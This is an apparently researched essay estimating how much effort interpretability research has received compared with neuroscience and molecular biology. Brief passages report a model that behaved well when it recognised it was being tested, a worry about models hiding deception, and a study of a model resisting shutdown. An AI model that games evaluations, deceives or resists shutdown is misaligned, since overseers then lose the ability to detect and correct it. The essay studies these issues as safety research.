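# Would more researchers and funding speed up AI interpretability? A comparison with biology

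## Why does the size of the interpretability field matter to whether it can succeed?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does through the computations inside it. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and simple arithmetic that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers choose the arithmetic and the training procedure, but the parameters are set by training, which adjusts them in a vast number of small steps to improve the outputs. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, compared the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener can plant, water and weed around without knowing how it works.

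Anyone who holds a neural network's parameters can read all of them and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers know exactly what happens mathematically but not what it means. He described the field as an attempt at "the biology of AI". He compared training to evolution because both build intricate structures through many small improvements, and nothing in either process pushes those structures to be readable. Josh Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, likewise called his team's work "very much a biological type of analysis", as Futurism reported in 2026.

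Very large numbers of researchers have worked in molecular biology and neuroscience for decades, and they still only partly understand cells and brains. Interpretability has had at most a few hundred full-time researchers for a few years. Some people in the field find this encouraging, because its modest results may reflect its small size more than the difficulty of its subject, and more people and money might improve them.

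### What understanding a network would mean

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what researchers found when they looked for meaning in single neurons, the units of a network whose activations are each one number. Some neurons in image classifiers responded to cars or to wheels, but most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

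Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that stand for a recognisable concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the pattern must predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the pattern must change the behaviour connected with it. Anthropic's best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits activity into many features, few of them active at once. When they strengthened the feature, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

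A *circuit* is a set of connected features that together carry out a step of a model's computation. Amodei gives the example of a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The circuit shows that the model uses an intermediate step, "Texas", that its answer doesn't mention.

Partial understanding means correctly explaining some of a network's features and circuits, well enough to predict or change some of its behaviour. The field's understanding is currently partial in this sense. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3 per cent. Explanations of particular behaviours have gaps too. Barez and colleagues point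 out that an analysis can correctly identify a component that retrieves facts about Paris and still miss others that contribute to the same answer.

Interpretability can be useful even when researchers don't understand most of a network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team in December 2025, describes an example from Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour its developers would not want) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

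Full understanding is harder to define. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends it as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (also December 2025). He concedes that it has no precise definition, but he proposes ways to measure progress towards it. One is to write explanations of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with those the explanations predict, and see whether the network still performs as well. Another is to check that a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker versions.

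A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought people could not reach its goal however large the field, because a network inherits more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. On this view, asking only that a person be able to answer any single question, given enough time, would not help either, because being certain of the answer requires showing that no structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. The objection seems right about certainty, but it does not apply to the lesser goal of finding general principles, which the field also lacks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science", without compact mathematical laws.

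Biology is a precedent only for partial understanding. Nobody can account for everything a cell does, but Nanda remarked to Wiblin that many cancer treatments rest on knowledge of how cells work. Partial understanding may not be enough for AI. Wiblin raised the worry that a model's deception might sit in the 10% or 1% that nobody had understood, and Nanda agreed that interpretability alone should not be expected to prove a model safe.

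### The argument from field size

Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, makes the most explicit case from the size of the field in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). He observes that scientists have come to understand other complex systems, biological ones among them, guesses that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full time, and concludes that it would be "remarkable to walk away" so early. Set out in steps, with the gaps filled in, the reasoning runs:

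1. Biology has yielded useful partial understanding of systems that nobody designed.
2. That took a very large effort, by many people over many decades.
3. Interpretability has had little effort so far.
4. Slow progress up to now is therefore weak evidence that interpretability will fail.
5. More effort should therefore bring more understanding.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 can be checked by counting how much research effort has gone into each field. Step 4 also assumes that a year of work on a neural network is worth roughly as much as a year of work on a cell or a brain. If it is worth far more, interpretability has had a fairer trial than one would judge from its headcount. Step 4 depends on the field's record too, since a lack of effort would be a weaker excuse if output had failed to grow as effort grew. Step 5 is a claim about what additional researchers achieve.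 Testing it requires a way to measure that, and evidence on whether biology sped up as it expanded, how quickly a young field can make use of newcomers, and whether AI systems could do some of the work instead.

The reasoning behind step 4 is sound but limited. Evidence counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field with good prospects would look as unimpressive as interpretability does now with probability 0.8, and a hopeless one with probability 0.9. Someone who started with a 50% estimate of good prospects should then lower it to 47%. But small size could excuse poor results in any small field, including hopeless ones, so it gives no positive reason to expect success. That reason has to come from premise 1, and biology is a precedent chosen in hindsight because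 it worked.

It is also unclear what biology's large effort consisted of. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), neuroscientists spent decades breaking broad questions about neural mechanisms into more precise ones, for instance by separating what a component represents from what downstream neurons pick up. Interpretability researchers may be able to borrow those distinctions, in which case they would need less effort than the comparison implies. If they have to work out their own, hiring ten times as many people might not get them there ten times sooner.

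### Where the main participants stand

After listing the ways in which a network is easier to experiment on than a brain, Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability has the disadvantage of "not being an enormous field that has existed for decades". He wants more talented people in all of AI safety, including interpretability, but thinks that interpretability already attracts a disproportionate share of them because its problems are so appealing and its teaching materials are better than those of newer areas.

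In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He writes that "AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists." His argument does not address the number of researchers. The word "designed" is also too strong. People designed the architecture, but the features and circuits came out of training, which is why people compare neural networks with biology. Potts says he still has no success story in AI safety to point to.

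Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent because it is in a race with the intelligence of the models. He asks other AI companies to put more resources into the field and academics to take it up. He also asks neuroscientists to consider moving into it, since data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. He says recent work on circuits has opened many directions that people can pursue in parallel. Parallel work matters to the argument because newcomers add little if they all have to wait for the same result. Amodei and Ho both lead companies with a commercial stake in interpretability, and Amodei says Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage from it.

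Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that funders should scale down mechanistic interpretability. They write that companies and research institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into it for more than a decade, with "roughly nonexistent" returns. Their second argument would hold for a field of any size. A frontier model's parameters fill terabytes, they say, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies. If so short a description could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably have been much smaller.

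They also draw on the same sciences as the optimists. They argue that biologists do not start from subatomic particles, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron, so interpretability researchers should begin with patterns across the whole network and work down. Hendrycks has helped develop representation engineering, which takes this approach. When Wiblin raised a similar objection, Nanda replied that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet medicine still benefits from studying them. He added that he could not predict which level of description would prove most useful. Biology supports neither side on this point, because biologists work at many levels at once. The objection about compression is stronger, but it is much more of an argument against full understanding than against partial understanding.

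The Google DeepMind team's position falls in between. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reports "genuine partial progress" and says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though it accepts that time and investment might change this. In a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers argue that interpretability can do a great deal of good without near-complete understanding.

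### The same comparison as a reason for pessimism

Premise 2 is a reason to excuse slow progress in the past, but also to expect slow progress in the future. If a useful degree of understanding takes 100,000 researcher-years (again an invented figure), a field of 500 people needs 200 years. A field of 5,000 would need 20, assuming they lose no efficiency by working in parallel. The more an optimist's argument relies on the size of biology's effort, the longer it implies a small field will take.

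AI developers may not allow that much time. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. In the same essay, he said that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Nanda's pessimism is also about time. Wiblin summarises his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", because the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman systems. A sympathetic commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought that a promising line of work should mean one that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, plus perhaps a lot of AI labour.

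The comparison with biology can therefore support both hope that interpretability can succeed and pessimism about how soon it will. The pessimism is unwarranted only if a year of work on neural networks produces much more progress than a year of work on cells, the field can grow very fast without waste, or AI systems take over much of the research.

### Average, marginal and proportional returns

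People who disagree over funding often conflate three quantities. Suppose a field of 100 researchers produces 50 useful findings a year, and the total rises to 70 when another 100 join.

The *average return* is total output divided by total effort. It fell from 0.5 findings per researcher before the expansion to 0.35 after it. The *marginal return* is the extra output divided by the extra effort. The 100 newcomers added 20 findings, or 0.2 each. Returns would have been *proportional* if doubling the researchers had doubled the findings to 100. Economists measure how output responds to an input by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when the input rises by one per cent. Proportional returns have an elasticity of 1, and in this example it is about 0.49.

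In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott report a low average return over the past decade and recommend a cut. Whether to cut depends on the future marginal return, and a low past average is only indirect evidence of that. A field may spend years on tools that fail before finding one that works and lets each new researcher accomplish more than the early ones did, or it may keep failing. Ho and Amodei's arguments require only a marginal return high enough to justify the cost, and the 100 newcomers in the example might well be worth their salaries even though they raised output by just 40%. The claim that twice as many people would bring understanding twice as fast is much stronger, because it requires an elasticity of 1.

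Google DeepMind's researchers are comparing approaches within interpretability when they advise that "on the margin" more people should take their pragmatic approach. Nanda compares interpretability with other parts of AI safety when he suggests to Wiblin that a newcomer with no strong preference should choose a more neglected part. His advice could be right even if another interpretability researcher would be very useful, provided that person would be more useful elsewhere.

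## How much research effort has gone into each field?

To check the premises that biology took a very large research effort and that interpretability has had little, we need to count researchers and the years they have worked. But nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers, and estimates of their number can differ nearly tenfold depending on who is counted.

### Who counts as an interpretability researcher?

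Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. One FTE is one full-time job or two half-time ones. The list has 67 active organisations, with a total of 604 FTEs. McAleese labels ten of them "interpretability", and these have 122 FTEs: 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire, 15 at the research lab Transluce, 12 in David Bau's academic group and 26 in six smaller organisations.

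McAleese gives each organisation only one label, which distorts the interpretability total. Google DeepMind's 30 people are counted under miscellaneous safety research, although they include Nanda's interpretability team. Adding all 30 to his total of 122 gives 152, close to Ho's guess of fewer than 150. Both numbers are guesses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. McAleese said he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output and then made an intuitive estimate. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen since his previous edition, and inferred that the current ones were probably 50% to 100% too low. Raising the 122 by that much gives 183 to 244, which fits the "couple of hundred people" that Nanda mentioned to Wiblin in July 2025.

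A later count shows how much the total depends on method. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find everyone working full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* in Mint, which ran her column. McAleese's technical table lists 85 people at the first three companies and omits xAI. Glass.ai included people who find security bugs for rewards, temporary fellows, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Anthropic still objected that its figure of 119 was materially too low.

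Neither count separates interpretability from other safety work inside a company. If McAleese undercounted interpretability researchers by the same factor as safety staff under Glass.ai's definition, his count of 122 would rise to about 535. That is probably too high, since many of the people Glass.ai added do no research, but it makes a field of several hundred plausible.

A bigger gap in McAleese's count is university research. He counts teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, which leaves out people such as a doctoral student in a language-processing group who spends half the week studying what a model represents. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace this gap to the field's history. Mechanistic interpretability developed largely on blogs and forums, while academics in natural language processing developed their own methods for studying the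 inside of models. One of these is probing, which means training a small classifier on a network's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. When the two communities met, the academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. Many people now class probing as mechanistic interpretability, including some work that predates the term.

No published count covers these academics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities and said academia had no shortage of students. An assumed present headcount of 1,000 FTEs seems a generous allowance for academic, part-time and unlisted work. This assumption is useful mainly because it is hard to argue that the true figure is much higher.

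The purpose of the work is changing too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing networks and towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change in Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. These researchers still explain behaviour by looking at a network's internals, so they belong in the count. But the effort going into *full* understanding is smaller than that count suggests, and it may now be falling even as the field grows.

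### What the paper counts add

Counts of papers differ far more than counts of people. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used software to assign topics to 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. The software matched key phrases, mostly from titles and authors' keywords, to a fixed vocabulary. Mechanistic interpretability had 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, when it appeared at three of the five conferences. Those 100 papers were 0.5% of that year's 19,800. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had about 1,200.

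Khanbayov and Kurban project 300 to 500 mechanistic interpretability papers a year by 2027, which would be at least a tripling. But when they tested their method for spotting rising topics on earlier data, only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to triple.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found fewer papers when they searched Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, for "mechanistic interpretability". They got 3 results for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence", a much wider field, returned 1,963 for 2024. They warn that such searches miss work that does not use the phrase, as well as everything published on blogs. Searches can also return irrelevant papers, as in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, where most of their results were about mechanistic explanations in medicine.

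At the other extreme, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collects about 13,000 papers and blog posts on the mechanisms of AI models for a system that automates interpretability research. Most come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and a language model extracted each item's methods and subject. Three people checked 100 random records and found them at least 90% accurate overall. The collection covers many years, while the other counts cover only one, and it defines interpretability very broadly. It includes both probing and SHAP, a technique that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs and can be used without examining the network's internals.

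So the figures 23, 100 and 13,000 measure different things. The conference count is the most useful check on the headcount. If a conference paper takes about one researcher-year, split among its authors, the 100 papers of 2025 took about 100 researcher-years. That is consistent with a field of a couple of hundred people who also publish elsewhere, but would be hard to reconcile with a field of several thousand unless most of them avoided the interpretability label.

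### From headcount to researcher-years

The comparison with biology is about accumulated effort, which a single headcount doesn't measure. One researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year, so a field's total is the sum of its headcounts for every past year. No yearly headcounts exist for interpretability, but we can estimate them by assuming a growth rate.

Suppose the field has *N* people today and has grown by a constant fraction *g* each year. Its headcount *t* years ago was then *N* / (1 + *g*)^*t*. Adding up all past years, with growth treated as continuous, gives

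total researcher-years = *N* / ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. McAleese estimates that technical AI safety as a whole has grown by 21% a year. Since ln(1.21) is about 0.19, the accumulated total is about 5.2 times the present headcount. Faster growth means that more of today's researchers arrived recently, so the same headcount implies less accumulated work.

| Present headcount | Total at 21% growth a year | Total at 50% | Total at 100% |
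|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 640 | 300 | 180 |
| 200 | 1,050 | 490 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 5,200 | 2,500 | 1,400 |

The figures in the 21% column are probably too high. McAleese fitted his growth rate to all of technical safety since 2010 and, for simplicity, assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 thought his estimate of about 50 people for that year was much too high, and McAleese agreed. Overstating the early years makes growth look slower than it was.

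In his introduction to the Nanda interview, Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If "a handful" means 5 and "hundreds" means 200, the headcount grew by about 109% a year, and the total effort over those five years was about 260 researcher-years.

The founding dates in McAleese's table provide another check on the growth formula. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and the other nine interpretability organisations between 2022 and 2024. If all ten had their present staff from their founding year through 2025, they would have accumulated about 410 researcher-years. If each began with one person and grew steadily to its present size, the total would be about 220. Both totals are well below the 640 researcher-years that the formula gives for the same 122 people. But both leave out Google DeepMind, most universities and everyone who worked on the subject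 before 2021, including the researchers who published the first work on circuits in 2020.

For a field of a couple of hundred people, 300 to 1,000 researcher-years by 2025 is a reasonable estimate. A thousand researcher-years equals 25 careers of 40 years. The estimate reaches 5,200 only with both the generous headcount and the slow growth rate, so that is a ceiling under the narrow definition of the field. Under the broad definition, the total could be a little higher. If each of Wang and colleagues' 13,000 studies took half a researcher-year, together they would represent 6,500 researcher-years.

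### Molecular biology and neuroscience

Biology may have had millions of researcher-years. The available figures are round and the boundaries of the fields are loose, so any estimate is accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

Research effort in neuroscience is easier to estimate because the field has one dominant professional body. The Society for Neuroscience was founded in 1969 with a few hundred members and has had roughly 30,000 to 40,000 for much of the time since 2010. If membership rose in a straight line from almost nothing in 1970 to 35,000 in 2010 and has stayed there since, the first 40 years contribute 700,000 member-years and the next 15 contribute 525,000, for a total of about 1.2 million.

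Counting member-years could overstate or understate research effort. Members include clinicians who do little research and students who spend part of their time on courses, but many neuroscientists never join, particularly outside North America. Halving the total to correct for the first error and doubling it to correct for the second gives a range of 0.6 to 2.4 million researcher-years, so "about a million" is a safer estimate for neuroscience than "millions".

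No single society's membership can stand for molecular biology, whose methods have spread through nearly all of biology. Doctorates are a better starting point. According to the annual survey of doctorates run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), American universities awarded roughly 3,500 doctorates a year in the biological sciences in the 1970s, and they now award more than 8,000. That comes to something like 300,000 since 1970. Getting from there to molecular biology takes three assumptions, all of them debatable:

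- Each doctorate stands for 15 years of research, including the years spent earning it. Some of these people left research at once and others stayed for 40 years. This gives 4.5 million researcher-years in the United States.
- Between a third and a half of that work was molecular biology in a broad sense, which leaves 1.5 to 2.25 million.
- The United States did between a quarter and a half of the world's work. The worldwide total is then 3 to 9 million.

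We can partly check the estimate of millions of researcher-years with figures from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. The NIH says its grants support more than 300,000 researchers. If they spend half their time on that research on average, they contribute 150,000 researcher-years annually, or a million in under seven years. This covers all of biomedicine, including clinical trials and neuroscience. If a third of it is molecular biology, American public funding alone pays for a million researcher-years of molecular biology every 20 years. "Millions" is therefore right for molecular biology, though the exact number is unknown.

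### The ratio

Dividing these totals by interpretability's gives a wide range of ratios. The low end of each range uses the upper limit of 5,200 researcher-years for interpretability. The high end uses 290 researcher-years, which assumes the field doubled every year to reach 200 people.

| Field | Researcher-years | Ratio to interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 0.6 to 2.4 million | about 100 to 8,000 |
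| Molecular biology | 3 to 9 million | about 600 to 30,000 |

Neuroscience has received between 1,100 and 4,100 times as much research effort as interpretability, based on estimates of 1.2 million for neuroscience and 290 to 1,050 for interpretability. Most of the uncertainty comes from interpretability, where the high estimate is 18 times the low one.

Biology also has far more papers than interpretability. PubMed holds nearly 40 million records, about 3,000 times as many as the 13,000 studies in Wang and colleagues' collection, but it covers all of medicine. If neuroscience accounts for a tenth of PubMed (a guess), the ratio for neuroscience is about 300. That is lower than the central estimate based on the number of researchers, mainly because the collection includes so much work that a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability would exclude.

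The headcounts define neuroscience more broadly than interpretability. Neuroscience includes everything from the chemistry of single channels in a cell membrane to the treatment of addiction, while interpretability includes only people who use the name or work at a known organisation. Much neuroscience research was not meant to explain how networks of neurons compute. If only a tenth of the field's 1.2 million researcher-years went into that question, the total would be 120,000, or about 114 times interpretability's 1,050. Interpretability also relies heavily on software, trained models and knowledge of model behaviour from the rest of machine learning. A like-for-like comparison might therefore give a ratio closer to a hundred than to several thousand.

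Both premises hold either way, because even the smallest of these ratios is large, and no plausible correction to the headcount would bring interpretability's accumulated effort close to that of either science.

The gap in current workforce is much smaller than the gap in accumulated researcher-years. The Society for Neuroscience has about 175 times as many members as interpretability has researchers if Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred is right, and 35 times as many if the true figure is 1,000. Interpretability could in principle close that gap by hiring, but matching the accumulated total would take much longer. A field that started with 200 people and 1,050 researcher-years and grew by 21% a year would need about 37 years to reach 1.2 million researcher-years, and by then it would employ more than 200,000 people. If it grew overnight to 35,000 people and stayed at that size, it would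 still need 34 years.

### Money and computing power

Spending is in one respect a better measure of effort than headcount, because it covers equipment as well as people. For biology, it is publicly recorded. The NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, has grown more unevenly since, and was about $47 billion in 2024. The NIH spends around $10 billion a year on neuroscience. It gave the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme that develops tools for recording and mapping brain activity, about $680 million in 2023 and about $400 million in 2024.

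Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for interpretability. AI companies do not report what their interpretability teams cost, and most grant programmes combine interpretability with other safety research. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million, with interpretability among many eligible topics. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, also for a range of subjects. Interpretability's share of each programme was certainly smaller than the total.

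The interpretability start-up Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, overheads and computing, that would pay for 100 researcher-years, or about a tenth of the field's accumulated total on the slow-growth estimate. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI later held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The valuation suggests that a promising interpretability company can raise money, but it is the price investors put on the whole company, so it shouldn't be added to research spending.

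Annual spending on interpretability has to be estimated roughly from the headcount. At $300,000 to $1 million per person, a range that covers both cheap doctoral students and expensive company researchers with large computing budgets, 200 people cost $60 million to $200 million a year. The NIH budget is roughly 200 to 800 times as large, and its spending on neuroscience is 50 to 170 times as large. The BRAIN Initiative, a major national programme to build tools for studying the brain, had budgets in 2023 and 2024 that were only 2 to 11 times as large. Spending on interpretability is therefore tiny beside spending on biology as a whole, but it may already be fairly close to that of the BRAIN Initiative.

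A headcount doesn't include computing power, and interpretability projects vary widely in how much they need. Nanda told Wiblin about a project on why a model resisted being shut down, which needed hardly any because his team only had to read the model's written reasoning and vary the instructions. He said that people outside the large companies could do such work on open models. Training a sparse autoencoder on a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run the model over a very large body of text and record its activations.

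Interpretability researchers have unequal access to models and computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. That is far more than a university can afford. Studying a finished model costs much less, but researchers still need access to it and the hardware to run it. Goodfire has already extracted activations from a model with a trillion parameters, IBTimes UK reports. A company researcher with that kind of access and a doctoral student with a few processors each count as one FTE, though they can run very different experiments.

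The companies control most of this input, and their commitments can be short-lived. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety research team, a commitment probably worth far more than the team's salaries. It dissolved the team within a year, according to Mint. Funding another hundred interpretability researchers may therefore add much less research effort than one would expect from the headcount, unless the funder also pays for the computing power and model access their experiments require.

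## Is a year of work on a neural network worth a year of work on a cell or a brain?

On the central estimates, neuroscience has had more than a thousand times as much research effort as interpretability, but that comparison counts every researcher-year equally. Correcting it requires an exchange rate, the number of researcher-years of biology that yield as much understanding as one of interpretability. If the rate is ten, a thousandfold gap shrinks to a hundredfold. Nobody has measured the rate, but there is evidence about what raises and lowers it.

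### Experiments that neuroscientists cannot run

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed six advantages he had over neuroscientists in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He admitted that he knew little about neuroscience, though Nanda has since made several of the same points. Neuroscientists can make noisy recordings of only some of a brain's neurons, for a limited time. Olah could record how every neuron in a network responded to millions of images, and return to the same unchanged neurons if he missed something. Small recordings were "essentially instant". He also had the strength, or weight, of every connection, which a map of a brain's wiring does not include.

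Interventions are just as easy. Nanda described one method, activation patching, to Wiblin. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asks the same question about Babe Ruth, but makes one chunk of the network behave as it did for Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that chunk probably holds the knowledge of Jordan's sport. Nobody can rerun a human brain in exactly the same state with one thing changed.

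Researchers can also start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. If the result is a whole dog's head, the neuron probably detects heads. If only an ear appears, the neuron may have responded to dogs' heads just because they have ears. Olah thought telling these cases apart was among the hardest problems in understanding neurons.

Researchers can also all study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all knew that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detected cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and other laboratories never get to study it.

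One of Olah's advantages, the small number of distinct neurons to study, has weakened since 2021. Image networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture, so the early visual layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a small team to look at them all. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million. Language models also reuse weights, across the positions in a text, but with 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, they are still far too large for a small team to examine in full.

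### What it costs to map a brain

Researchers have a neural network's full wiring from the start, but getting the same information from an animal takes a great deal of work. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of one fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the contacts between neurons. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images but made many errors. Correcting them took an estimated 33 person-years, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* by UKRI, the British public research funder. That estimate does not include taking the images or writing the software. FlyWire, the consortium behind the map, included 287 researchers and teams in more than 76 laboratories, and volunteers also helped.

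A mouse brain is harder to map. In 2016 the US government began MICrONS, a $100 million programme to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain (The New York Times, 2025). More than 150 researchers took part (GeekWire). *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the resulting dataset, which contains more than 200,000 cells, half a billion synapses and recordings of about 75,000 neurons. The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the piece being mapped (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*).

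A researcher can get the equivalent map of an open AI model by downloading a file. At the $500,000 per researcher-year assumed earlier, the MICrONS budget would fund a field of 200 interpretability researchers for a year.

Researchers still have to make sense of the data, so the benefit of these savings depends on how much of the year would otherwise go to obtaining it. Suppose a neuroscientist spends a share *p* of the year obtaining data that would take no time to get from a neural network. If everything else takes equally long in both fields, a year on the network is worth 1 / (1 − *p*) years on the brain. That is two years if obtaining data takes half the neuroscientist's year, and ten if it takes 90%. The formula understates the network's advantage when an experiment is impossible on a brain regardless of funding, and overstates it to the extent that interpretability researchers spend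 time on chores of their own, such as getting large models to run.

Biologists are also getting faster. Correcting an earlier map of part of a fly's brain took 50 person-years for about 20,000 largely complete neurons, so FlyWire handled about ten times as many neurons per person-year. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting a map of the whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project could take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a possible way to do it in about five years for $100 million. If this projection is even roughly right, a year of neuroscience will be worth much more than it was in the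 past, and interpretability's advantage in data will shrink.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Even complete data may not reveal how a system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I computer. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check their results. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and could record or disable any of them. They had the chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as an animal's behaviour.

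First they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing some of the others stopped just one game. Those transistors only carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

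Their recordings were also misleading. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions got some connections right and others wrong. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, they did find the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods recovered the basic organisation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

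Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from chips to brains, and they studied only the start of three games. They think disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something close to that by writing prompts that differ in one word. The study is therefore a better argument against collecting data indiscriminately than against controlled experiments.

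Even controlled experiments can mislead. Nanda told Wiblin about researchers who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the old fact. An edited model might also give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace after a mention of the Eiffel Tower.

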